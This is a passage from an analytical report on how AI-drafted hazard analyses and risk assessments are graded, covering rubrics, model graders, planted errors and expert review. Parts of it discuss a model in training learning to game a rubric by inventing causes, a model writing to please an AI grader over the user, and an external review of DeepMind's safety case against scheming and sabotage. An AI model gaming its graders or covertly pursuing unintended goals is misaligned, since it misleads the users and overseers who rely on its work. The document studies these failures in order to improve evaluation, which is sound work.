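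Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertLongBench*, used models in this way to grade AI drafts of professional documents, from legal case summaries to short descriptions of cybersecurity risks. Experts designed or validated the rubrics, and people wrote a reference document for each of the 1,050 tasks. One model pulled out what a draft said about each item in the rubric, and GPT-4o then judged whether it matched what the reference said. For the pump, the comparison might look like this:

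| Rubric item | Reference | Draft | Item present? | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could be hurt? | The wearer | The wearer | Yes | Yes |
| What could stop the insulin? | A crashing app drains the battery | A blocked tube | Yes | No |
| What should the company do? | Limit how often the app reconnects | Add a blockage alarm | Yes | No |

A rater who checks only whether each item is present would give this draft full marks, but only one item in three matches. Ruan and colleagues found a similar gap. The models they tested produced content for more than 67% of the required items, but even the best one averaged an F1 score of only 26.8%. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI drafts can look complete without being right. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. Some of the mismatches may also have been correct, since a blocked tube can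 stop the insulin.

The method is cheap to run. Scores from Qwen2.5-72B, a model anyone can download, correlated at 0.88 with GPT-4o's. A manufacturer could run such a model on its own computers to keep its threat models confidential. Experts still have to write the rubric, which took more than ten hours for the legal summaries, but they can reuse it for every summary.

Ruan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually agreed on whether an item matched, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.89 on four kinds of task. That is far higher than the near-chance agreement between models that reviewed whole safety cases. Comparing one item with a reference is a much narrower job than judging an argument. Both models could still differ from an expert, because the kappas measure only their agreement with each other.

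### Agreement with experts

Some of the better results come from *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems, such as robots, that act in the physical world. Two experts judged 400 responses separately and then settled their disagreements. They checked whether each response identified the source of the risk and chose a suitable next action, with any clarifying question or safety constraints that applied. GPT-5 agreed with the experts more closely than any other model grader. In one set of 100 responses, the experts failed 51, and GPT-5 passed only three of those, a false positive rate of 5.9%.

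The model grader in the SAFARI study of car hazards also matched experts well, but it had an expert's text to compare with each draft. A company grading a new hazard analysis usually has no such text, because it used a model to avoid having an expert write one.

About half of the responses in *EmbodiSafety* should have failed. When dangerous items are rarer, a grader can agree with an expert most of the time and still be useless for finding them. In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a model grader agreed with a person's safety-risk labels on 72.2% of items. The person had labelled 79.6% of the items as having no risk, so a program that always answered "no risk" would have agreed more often. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.14. The grader mislabelled all 11 items that the person had labelled as risky.

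That result sounds slightly worse than it is. The label had to match exactly, and kappa could only have been above zero if the grader had flagged some of the 11 under a different risk label. The same person wrote the items and the labels, so nobody else checked whether the labels were right. But the grader's instructions described the expected behaviour for each item, and a grader in ordinary use might not have that help.

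The wording of the instructions can matter a great deal. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, as judged by experts. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, with a standard prompt and a more aggressive one:

| Prompt | Unsound proposals caught | Sound proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 100% |
| Aggressive | 55.6% | 74.4% |

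With the standard prompt, the model passed almost everything. The aggressive prompt made it reject a quarter of the sound proposals, but also raised the average of the two figures from 53% to 65%, so the change did more than make the model harsher. A safety team might accept losing some sound proposals at first, because an engineer can quickly rescue a good draft, whereas nobody may look again at a bad one that passed. The team would have to measure both rates before relying on the grader, and again whenever someone edits the prompt.

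### Choosing between research proposals

Graders have to judge research proposals, like risk assessments, before anyone knows the outcome. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They scored them first alone and then after discussing them with a partner. The team used these scores to choose 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had strong confidence in the scores and had put the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Scores from researchers outside that discussion were higher for the proposal this researcher had scored higher about 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

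None of the other models did clearly better than guessing. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests doesn't guarantee good judgement of research proposals.

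The human figure is also rough. The team estimated it using another researcher's score for each proposal, and the two scores in a pair often came from different researchers. Agreement was 83% when the same researcher had scored both proposals, but this was the case for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which Claude had written the two proposals in response to different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same test, Fable 5 was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, well below what guessing would give.

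The likely explanation is that the models gave too much credit for answering the question, even though they and the researchers were instructed by the same rubric not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that answering it had driven 42% of their choices, compared with 5% for the other pairs. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

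A model that sees the original request when grading a hazard analysis could make the same mistake, rewarding a draft that follows the request neatly over one that points out a danger nobody asked about. Hiding the request would help, but would also make it harder to judge relevance, which is one of the tradecraft standards.

Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues dealt with this by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results, which a company could easily do too.

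The human rubric did help some models. Fable 5 scored 46% without it and 60% with it, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 went only from 58% to 59%. Fable 5 also did better with more time to reason.

Discussion alone did not bring the two pairs of researchers closer together. A researcher's preference matched those of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, which accounted for 65 of the 353 comparisons. This matters for agencies whose evaluators settle grades by discussion, because two people can persuade each other of something that another pair would reject.

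The researchers, working alone, also had only 90 minutes to grade 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model that reached 77% would have matched the researchers' quick preferences, but nobody has carried out the 135 research projects, so those preferences may or may not be right about which research is worth doing.

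### When a model writes the rubric

Ten hours of a lawyer's time is easy to justify for a rubric that will grade thousands of case summaries, but hard to justify for one that will grade a single unusual document. A model could write a rubric in seconds, but Ruan and colleagues considered this option and concluded that the models available in 2025 could not match the experts' rubrics.

Dhole (2026) compared model-written and human-written rubrics more systematically in *RubricRAG*. The human rubrics included ones that doctors had written for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health questions. Dhole had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, write rubrics for the same questions and scored how closely they matched the human ones in wording and meaning. Without examples, the model captured some of the general intent but missed much of the clinical detail. It did better when Dhole's system looked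 up the doctors' rubrics for similar questions and included them in the prompt.

A poor match doesn't prove that a rubric is bad, because two doctors might also write different criteria for the same question. Larger models might do better as well. But missing detail is a serious fault in a rubric for risk documents. Compare two criteria for the pump's hazard analysis:

- General: "Identifies the main hazards and explains the cause of each."
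- Specific: "Explains what happens to the pump's battery if the app keeps reconnecting."

Almost any AI draft would pass the general criterion, but to pass the specific one it would have to address the fault behind Tandem's recall. A model that can't generate specific criteria may fall back on format and length, which can be graded in any document, though Dhole's scores don't show whether Qwen did this.

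Dhole also tested how much detail matters when people write the criteria. Model graders had to tell good health answers from bad ones using either five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria that many questions shared, or criteria specific to each question. The question-specific criteria worked best. With broader criteria, the graders often marked both answers as satisfactory, so the answers tied.

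This was a fairly easy test for the specific criteria. Dhole produced each bad answer by telling a model to follow criteria written for unrelated questions, so the answer was likely to miss what the doctors wanted. An answer that is right except for one wrong dose would be harder to catch.

The result still matters for the ODNI Rating Scale, whose nine standards apply to any intelligence report and so are closer to the general criteria. An agency could add specific criteria for each report, but somebody would have to know what to ask for. An engineer who could have written the criterion about reconnecting in January 2024 would already have foreseen the recall and could have told the company.

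People can also write the rubric themselves and have a model criticise it. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that grades a user's rubric against a "rubric-of-rubrics" and suggests improvements. In an experiment with 36 people, those who used the tool produced better rubrics than those who received simpler kinds of feedback. A model scored the rubrics, but its scores aligned well with those of two human experts. Such a tool could flag that "thoroughly" needs a definition, which would have helped the three raters who confused thoroughness with length. It is much less likely to flag that a rubric for an insulin pump leaves out the phone's operating system.

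### Training a model to score well

Developers also use rubrics to train models. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a piece of code, but it can't check an essay in that way. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe how developers have turned to rubrics to fill this gap. The model being trained writes an answer, a model grader decides whether it meets each criterion, and the model gets a reward, which in a simple version is

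reward = criteria met / total criteria

Training then makes answers like those that earned a high reward more likely. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how this can go wrong when a model has written the rubric.

In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

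In the other, the rubric requires a definition of convergence but doesn't say what it should contain, so the grader gives full marks to an answer that defines convergence wrongly.

A rater who grades a single draft may never run into such a gap. A model in training is more likely to find it because it tries a huge number of answers and learns to repeat those that get the highest reward. Suppose a developer trains a model to write hazard analyses, using four criteria that check whether every hazard has a cause, a harm, a control and a severity rating. A careful draft that leaves one cause blank because the evidence is unclear meets three criteria and gets a reward of 0.75. A draft that invents a cause gets 1. Over many rounds, the model learns to invent causes, and its hazard analyses look increasingly good to anyone who uses the same rubric.

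Yang and colleagues look for loopholes in the rubric and close them before training starts. One AI agent writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another confirms that the answer is bad. A third agent rewrites the rubric so that the answer fails, and a reviewer checks that the new version keeps the valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

The repaired rubrics picked the better answer in 77.09% of test pairs where one answer was known to be better, compared with 70.11% for rubrics a model had written in one go and 73.97% for the best rival method. The gains were largest on reasoning, mathematics and knowledge questions, at 12 to 13 percentage points. Models trained with the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the repaired rubrics still failed to pick the better answer in nearly a quarter of pairs, and none of the test sets consisted of long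 risk documents.

Safety engineers could use this attack without training a model. Before adopting a rubric, they could ask an existing model for the worst hazard analysis that would still get full marks. If an analysis with nonsense in every column passes, the rubric should be revised.

This could be worthwhile even for organisations that only use other companies' models. In the November review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, which may not be what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but if it is right, a company that puts its rubric in the prompt may get drafts written to satisfy the rubric from the start.

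### Drafters and graders from the same family

In Yang and colleagues' main tests, the agents that attacked, reviewed and repaired rubrics all ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An error that this model doesn't detect is therefore likely to remain after every round. The same problem can arise whenever one model grades another from the same family, because the two usually share much of their training data and may have learned the same mistakes.

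Suppose a model doesn't know that a phone will keep relaunching a crashed app, so its hazard analysis for the pump leaves out the drained battery. A grader with the same gap in its knowledge would find nothing missing. Running the grader five more times would probably give the same verdict, so its inter-rater reliability would look excellent.

A grader whose mistakes were unrelated to the drafter's would be much more useful than one that made the same mistakes. If a draft contains ten errors and the unrelated grader overlooks one error in five, it will catch about eight. A grader that shares the drafter's mistakes could also overlook one error in five in most documents, yet miss nearly all ten in this draft. The company would not discover this by testing the grader on documents people wrote.

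No published study seems to have measured how large this effect is for risk documents. Ruan and colleagues mention advice to use graders from several model families, but they used only GPT-4o, which was also one of the 11 models they graded. They justified this by its low cost and its close agreement with Gemini. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, and having a human reference for every item probably limited the effect. But models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they can make the same mistakes.

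To test whether graders share blind spots with models from their own family, researchers could have experts list the errors in drafts from two model families, then have a grader from each family look for errors in all the drafts. If each grader missed a larger share of the errors in its own family's drafts, that would be evidence that they do. Using graders from both families would distinguish this from one grader being worse overall or one family's errors being harder to spot.

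## Which grading methods make errors count?

If a report needed sound logic to pass, the polished report with 21 points could no longer outrank the plain one with 16. But this works only if a rater notices the mistake, and in experiments with planted errors, people and models both missed many of them. Searching directly for flaws may help raters catch bad arguments, and having a second team repeat the analysis is probably the best way to find a missing hazard. Both methods take skilled people's time, and there isn't much direct evidence yet that either works.

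### Searching for flaws

Raters using the ODNI Rating Scale start at zero and add points for each virtue they find. van Gelder (2019), in *What might an alternative to the ODNI rating scale be like*, proposed the reverse: raters look for specific flaws and deduct for each one according to its severity. Ashley Barnett, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne's Hunt Laboratory, developed this idea into the Reasoning Stress Test. Hunt Lab's *Analytic Leadership* lists four steps, which might go like this for the polished report on insulin pumps:

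1. Review the reasoning. The report concludes that an attack is very unlikely because nobody has recorded one.
2. Identify flaws. The pumps don't log who sent a command, so the records would look the same if there had been attacks.
3. Evaluate the impact. The main conclusion depends on this inference, so the flaw is fatal.
4. Fix the flaws. The analyst should lower the stated confidence and recommend better logging.

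Van Gelder suggested a rule under which one fatal flaw makes the overall rating "poor", however good the charts are. A plain report loses nothing for having no charts, since that isn't a flaw in its reasoning. Its writer also gets a list of things to fix, which is more useful than a score such as 16.

To compare the test with the Rating Scale, the laboratory randomly assigned volunteers to learn one of the two methods, then had them evaluate 18 fictional intelligence products that an expert panel had already assessed. Data collection ended on July 12, 2021, according to Hunt Lab's *Evaluating Reasoning in Intelligence Analysis*, but the laboratory does not appear to have published any results. It nevertheless teaches the method to intelligence managers several times a year. Even a good result would show only that raters using the test agree with experts, not that the reports they prefer are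 more often right.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that directed searching helps. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, recounts a 1995 experiment on software requirements in which inspectors who worked from scenarios found more faults than those who used a checklist or no set method. To test language models, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, made 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiment designs, each with an original from a published paper and a copy containing one planted flaw. On a harder subset, models did better when the researchers told them that one design had a flaw than when they simply asked which was sounder. Naming the kind of flaw helped even more. This test favors directed searching, though, because every pair contained a flaw, which a rater can't assume of a new hazard analysis.

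A rater who expects flaws may also report ones that don't exist. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a search for contradictions in the rules that govern an AI model's behaviour. One of the simpler methods reported 221 contradictions, and human reviewers confirmed three. A grader who deducted a point for each would have been wrong 218 times. A common mistake was to notice tension between two passages but miss a nearby exception that resolved it.

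Deducting marks for flaws also favours documents that say very little. A hazard analysis with a single correct row would get full marks unless omissions counted as flaws. A standard list of flaws can help raters look for gaps, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers one for safety cases, with seven broad categories. But its examples come from only six safety arguments, so raters would be unwise to rely on it alone.

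### Gates and multiplication

An agency that wants to keep its rubric can change how it combines the marks. It can use a gating criterion, which a document must pass regardless of its other marks, or multiply the marks so that a zero on any standard makes the total zero.

The polished report's only zero was for logic, and the plain one's only zero was for visuals. Here is what happens to their marks:

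| How the marks are combined | Polished report | Plain report |
|---|---|---|
| Add them | 21 | 16 |
| Require at least 2 for logic, then add | Fails | Passes with 16 |
| Multiply them | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply them, leaving out visuals | 0 | 288 |
| Multiply them, with the levels numbered 1 to 4 | 16,384 | 3,888 |

The gate gives the result we want. Multiplication penalizes a missing chart as heavily as a fatal error of logic, as van Gelder also points out. Leaving visuals out of the score fixes this case, but the last row shows a deeper problem. If the agency numbers its four levels 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, the polished report wins by more than four to one, even though the raters' judgments are the same.

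Engineers have a similar problem when they rank hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports FMEA scores for lung radiotherapy at a British centre. Coaching patients' breathing when they didn't need it, which can enlarge the area treated, scored 5 × 8 × 10 = 400. Staff overriding a failed dose check scored 9 × 4 × 10 = 360, so the more severe failure ranked lower. The researchers also ranked the failures by severity first, using the other two scores only to break ties, and this put the overridden dose check well ahead.

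The scores multiplied to get these products were inconsistent too. When staff at that centre individually scored 34 failures, their scores for half of the failures differed by more than 5 points on at least one of the three scales. Multiplying such scores makes the disagreement worse. If severity and frequency are both 8, changing the detection score from 3 to 9 raises the product from 192 to 576.

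A gate is very easy to adopt, but it makes the result depend heavily on a single mark. Even the calibrated London students disagreed about logic, and a rater who missed the polished report's mistake would pass it with full marks. Using several gates can also fail too many good reports. If a sound report has a 10% chance of wrongly failing each of four independent gates, it has a 34% chance of failing at least one. It would be sensible to require raters to write down the error that caused each failure, and to have a second person review every failure.

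### Planting errors

One way to measure how often graders miss errors is to put known errors into a document and count how many the graders report. In the best-known experiment of this kind, researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found about three or fewer of the nine on average, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

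Training doesn't seem to solve this. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, feedback and mentoring with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the estimate was imprecise. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that an online tool helped early-career reviewers notice when reports of medical trials were missing required information, but rubrics are already good for that.

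Older models did worse than the *BMJ* reviewers, though on different papers and errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in machine-learning papers and had two open models review them. The models caught 12% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. When reviewing unaltered papers, they gave even the clearly rejected ones an average of at least 7 out of 10, compared with 3.4 from human reviewers. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several AI review systems on 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best system found 27% of the errors. It had logged some of the other errors but left them out of its review.

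Newer models can do much better if they have the right documents. Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 software designs and had Anthropic's Opus review them, with or without the conversation that produced the design. Model judges decided whether each review reported each defect.

| Planted defect | Design only | Design and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A contradiction, wrong fact or missing failure case visible in the design | 88% | 87% |
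| A decision left out of the design | 62% | 95% |
| A conflict with something agreed only in the conversation | 0.2% | 98% |

The 0.2% is partly a product of the experiment, because Farrag discarded conflicts that a model had spotted from the design alone. It is still a useful warning, because a grader with only the finished document can't know that it misreports something in another document. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship found the mistake by going back to the underlying intelligence.

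Checking citations is not enough either. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for grading research reports written by AI agents. The team replaced true claims with false ones, each with a source that supported it, and the score from an existing citation check did not change. They also wrote faulty versions of ten reports, with circular arguments or unsupported claims but equally fluent prose. Scores from an existing rubric fell by only about 9% on average, and some of the faulty reports outscored the sound ones. Scores from the team's own grader, which looks up evidence independently, fell by about 40%. The 9% drop is a rare measurement of how little a fatal flaw can lower a fluent report's score, though the sample was small and the team was testing its own tool.

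Ebadian and colleagues asked models to choose between a sound design and one intended to be flawed, showing each pair in both orders. The best models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, picked the sound design in both orders for about 78% to 79% of pairs. When models chose wrongly, they had often noticed the relevant issue but excused it, for instance because the flawed design was more specific or followed common practice. Some choices counted as wrong may have been reasonable, since human validation suggests that about 14% of the pairs did not contain a clear and consequential flaw.

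A company could use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose it plants ten errors in the pump's hazard analysis, and graders find six of them along with nine real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the graders found 60% of the real ones too, so there were about 15 in total and the graders missed six. But if real errors are harder to find and the graders found only 30% of them, there were 30 and the graders missed 21.

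The second figure may be closer to the truth, because planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which used a model to plant contradictions in papers, warns that unnatural wording may give them away. In a small test in *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 9 of 12 absurd insertions, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain", but only 6 of 12 claims whose meaning the researchers had reversed. The paper also cites a 2025 study of 83 published papers whose real errors had led to corrections or retractions. No model tested in that study found more than 21.1% of those errors.

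Planting errors takes fairly little work once an expert has written plausible ones and confirmed that a careful reader could find them. The company must list every planted error and remove them all afterwards, or the exercise could leave a false statement in a safety document.

### A second analysis

Planted errors test the graders but don't show which hazards a particular draft has left out. To find those, a second team can analyse the same system without seeing the draft, and the two teams can compare results. Either team could have missed a hazard that the other listed, so the second list can't be used as an answer key, and someone has to investigate each difference.

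The closest published example is an external review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both a good awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers searched the argument for defeaters, or reasons it might fail, and compared DeepMind's reasoning with their own list of ways a model could cause severe harm.

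They concluded that severe harm might not require exceptional stealth, and cited two accidents as evidence. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls let through a single harmful change.

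These examples weaken DeepMind's argument but don't refute it. Nobody at either company was trying to cause harm, and a saboteur might need more stealth than someone making an honest mistake. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, a rater who checked only whether DeepMind's conclusion followed from its premises could easily have failed to ask whether one of the premises was true.

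The review took about four person-months. The reviewers had read DeepMind's case before they drew up their own list, so they may have anchored on DeepMind's view of the problem. A blind second analysis would avoid that risk, but many organisations struggle to do even one analysis. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, hospital staff proposed 19 processes to analyse over six months and completed eight. They dropped seven because the participants didn't have time.

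The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose the draft for the pump has 20 real hazards, the second team finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The draft contains 12 of the second team's 15, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all the hazards, there are 20 / 0.8 = 25 in total. The two lists together cover 23, so about two are missing from both.

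This estimate assumes that the teams make unrelated mistakes. If neither team thinks about the phone's operating system, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. This is especially likely when both teams use the same model to brainstorm. The comparison is also much better for finding missing hazards than for settling how likely they are, as the ammonia plant exercise showed.

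### Pairs and panels

Choosing the better of two documents is easier than scoring one, for models as well as people. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score the two experiment designs in each pair separately, every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it compared them side by side. Opus 5 scored separate designs best, but it gave the sound design the higher score only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving models a rubric written for the specific item did not close the gap.

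Van Gelder (2019) explains in *Where might better ratings come from* that an agency can turn enough comparisons between reports into an overall rating for each one. Even novice raters in the study by Marcoci and colleagues picked the more accurate of two answers more often than not. But a comparison won't reveal a hazard that both drafts leave out. The order in which the options appear also matters. Opus 4.6 chose the sound design about 66% of the time but chose it in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so each pair needs at least two runs, one in each order.

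Averaging several raters' scores makes grades more consistent, but it can hide an error that only one rater noticed. If one rater gives the polished report 0 for logic and two others give it 3, the average is 2, which the Rating Scale calls "good" and which would pass the gate. A panel that wants errors to count should collect its members' objections and check each one instead of averaging their scores.

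Pooling works best when the raters miss different things. Farrag's model reviewed each design three times, and without the conversation it found 62% of the omitted decisions in an average review. If its misses had been unrelated across reviews, it would have missed only about 7 or 8 of the 141 omissions all three times, but it missed 43. Some of these may have left no trace in the document, so a different reviewer might have missed them too. But running one model three times is clearly not the same as having three independent raters.

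Extra findings also take time to read. The three pooled reviews gave the developer about 69 findings per design, many of them duplicates, but found only 54% of all planted defects, up from 50%. A five-stage review found 45% and took about five times as long as a single review.

### Scoring predictions

The most direct way to penalise a wrong risk assessment is to record its predictions and check them later. The writer gives each event a probability and a deadline, and the grader calculates a Brier score. No published study seems to have scored hazard analyses against later accidents in this way.

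Checking risk estimates against actual accidents is slow when accidents are rare. Suppose one engineer gives each of 20 independent hazards a 1% chance of causing an accident in the next year, and another gives each a 5% chance. A year with no accidents has an 82% chance if the first engineer is right and a 36% chance if the second is, so it favours the first only slightly. It would take about 300 hazard-years without an accident, or 15 years for these 20 hazards, to be 95% confident that the average annual chance is below 1%, and the company would have replaced the pump by then.

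The Brier score can also mislead in the short run. If an accident happens, the engineer who said 1% gets a larger penalty for that hazard (0.99², or 0.98) than the one who said 5% (0.95², or 0.90), even if 1% was the right estimate.

Failures that affect many users give much faster feedback. Tandem's faulty release led to injury reports within about two months. A company could also score predictions about warning signs, such as how many pumps will report a flat battery each month, because these happen more often than injuries. However, the most common warning signs may have little to do with the worst accidents. Part of Farrag's study used another quick outcome, defects in old designs that developers had later corrected.

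Intelligence agencies have more predictions to score, but their analysts seldom state them as numbers. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that analysts prefer words such as "likely" to percentages because they find them more effective. Confidence levels can't be scored instead, because no event can show that "moderate confidence" was wrong. National Intelligence University also says that agencies define these levels differently and that the distinction between confidence and probability is unclear.

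Even when an analyst gives numerical probabilities, one surprising event can't show that the analyst was overconfident. But if the analyst gives each of 100 events a 90% probability, about 90 should happen. If only 60 do, the analyst is badly overconfident, however carefully the reports explain their uncertainty.

### Which errors each method catches

The entries below are judgements based on this evidence, not measurements. A gate does not find errors by itself, and planting errors shows only what graders tend to miss.

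| Method | False statement | Omitted hazard | Bad inference | Misplaced confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw search | If the rater checks the sources | Only if the rater knows what to expect | Yes, often | Sometimes |
| Gating criterion | Makes it count once found | Only if the gate names the hazard | Makes it count once found | Makes it count once found |
| Planted errors | Show how often graders miss one | Show how often graders miss one | Show how often graders miss one | Hard to plant convincingly |
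| Independent second analysis | Sometimes | Yes, unless both teams miss it | If the teams reach different conclusions | If the teams give different probabilities |
| Paired comparison | Sometimes | Only if the other draft includes it | Often, but not reliably | Sometimes |
| Panel that pools objections | More often than one rater | If any member thinks of it | More often than one rater | Sometimes |
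| Scored predictions | Only if it leads to a wrong prediction | Only after an accident | Only if it leads to a wrong prediction | Yes, after many predictions |

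## How are criteria chosen, and who should choose them?

Every method in that table depends on someone deciding what counts as an error and how much it matters. An agency that makes sound logic a condition of passing, for example, has decided that a valid argument matters more than charts. These decisions enter rubrics in several ways, most of which give little say to the people a wrong assessment would hurt.

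### Where criteria come from

A legislature or agency can write criteria into law or policy, as Congress and ODNI did with the tradecraft standards. Analysts can't ignore such criteria, but such criteria change slowly. ODNI settled on the current nine standards in 2015, years before analysts could ask a chatbot for a draft. In June 2024, the Belfer Center's paper *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* recommended amending them. Two years later, the opinion piece in The Cipher Brief still called for standards covering the data a model used, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model, although its author acknowledged that a recent directive on AI does part of this.

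Engineers more often take their criteria from technical standards, which expert committees write. ISO 26262 is one such standard for cars, and Yu and colleagues gave their model reviewers criteria from the GSN standard. A shared standard makes documents from different companies easier to compare, but two engineers who follow ISO 26262 can still rate the same event differently.

Researchers can also ask people who do the work what good work looks like. The result is a practitioner-derived rubric. A well-known example for intelligence comes from Zelik, Patterson and Woods (2010), who drew on studies of professional analysts for *Measuring Attributes of Rigor in Information Analysis*. They describe eight attributes, each of which can be low, moderate or high. For the assessment of criminal attacks on insulin pumps, a rater might ask these questions:

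| Attribute | Question for the pump assessment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis exploration | Did the analyst consider that attacks might have happened unnoticed? |
| Information search | Did the search go beyond the first few reports? |
| Information validation | Did a second source confirm the malfunction records? |
| Stance analysis | Did the analyst ask what the manufacturer gains from its version of events? |
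| Sensitivity analysis | Would the conclusion survive if the records were incomplete? |
| Specialist collaboration | Did anyone who knows Bluetooth security contribute? |
| Information synthesis | Did the analyst connect the facts, or only list them? |
| Explanation critique | Did other people challenge the reasoning? |

The question about sensitivity analysis would have exposed the flaw in the polished report, whose conclusion depended on records that could not show an attack. But several of the attributes describe work that a finished document may not show. A language model can write "we consulted specialists" whether or not anybody did, so a rater applying these attributes to an AI draft would need a record of what the model looked up and who reviewed the draft.

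AI companies have started paying professionals to write criteria in bulk. For HealthBench (2025), OpenAI recruited 262 doctors, who wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. A criterion can add or subtract up to 10 points, so one dangerous piece of advice can cancel out several good ones. OpenAI checked 34 criteria more thoroughly than the rest. Several doctors judged whether each of these applied to a given conversation, and OpenAI kept it for that conversation only if most of them agreed that it did. OpenAI also found that a model grader agreed with doctors on these criteria about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

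HealthBench's criteria have been checked more than most rubrics, but the checking shows only that doctors agree with the criteria. It doesn't show whether patients do better with higher-scoring answers. OpenAI also recruited the doctors, designed the exercise, and makes some of the models that HealthBench grades.

Finally, researchers can write their own criteria, as did most of those who graded AI-drafted hazard analyses and threat models. This is quick, and the criteria can fit the question exactly. But it is also one reason scores for AI-drafted hazard analyses vary so much between studies.

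### Values and facts

Some criteria depend on what people care about and others on how the world works. Suppose the pump's manufacturer considers raising the low-battery alarm from 20% charge to 40%. Its engineers estimate that each year, for every 10,000 wearers, the change would prevent three emergencies but wake each wearer on 12 more nights. That is 120,000 disturbed nights, or 40,000 for each emergency prevented.

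The engineers can test those estimates by measuring how fast the battery drains and checking whether tired wearers start to ignore the alarm. But testing can't settle whether preventing one emergency is worth 40,000 disturbed nights. Wearers have a much better claim than the engineers to decide that, since they would experience both the emergencies and the disturbed nights.

Separating the two kinds of question makes it easier to divide the work of writing a rubric:

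| Question | Kind | Who should answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which injuries count as serious? | Value | Wearers, and a regulator acting for the public |
| How many false alarms are acceptable? | Value | Mainly wearers |
| Can a crashing app drain the battery? | Fact | Engineers, by testing it |
| Do raters understand "serious" in the same way? | Fact about the rubric | Measurement specialists |
| Is the remaining risk low enough to sell the pump? | Both | A regulator, using evidence that others can check |

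This division is a matter of judgement and will not always be neat. A severity rating of "critical" combines a prediction about what will happen with a view of how bad it would be, which is why Siddique could argue that the same robot movement deserves different ratings in a factory and in a home. A rubric can reduce the confusion by requiring the draft to describe who could be hurt and how badly, and then, as a separate step, to apply a scale that somebody else has chosen.

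Experts can wrongly present their own preferences as facts. The opposite mistake is to treat a factual question as a matter of opinion. For example, a vote among wearers, engineers and the regulator can't settle whether the app can drain the battery.

### Practitioners and measurement specialists

Practitioners often know which details matter, such as the clinical ones that Dhole's model left out of its health rubrics. In hazard analysis, practitioners are the most likely to think to ask what happens when the app keeps reconnecting.

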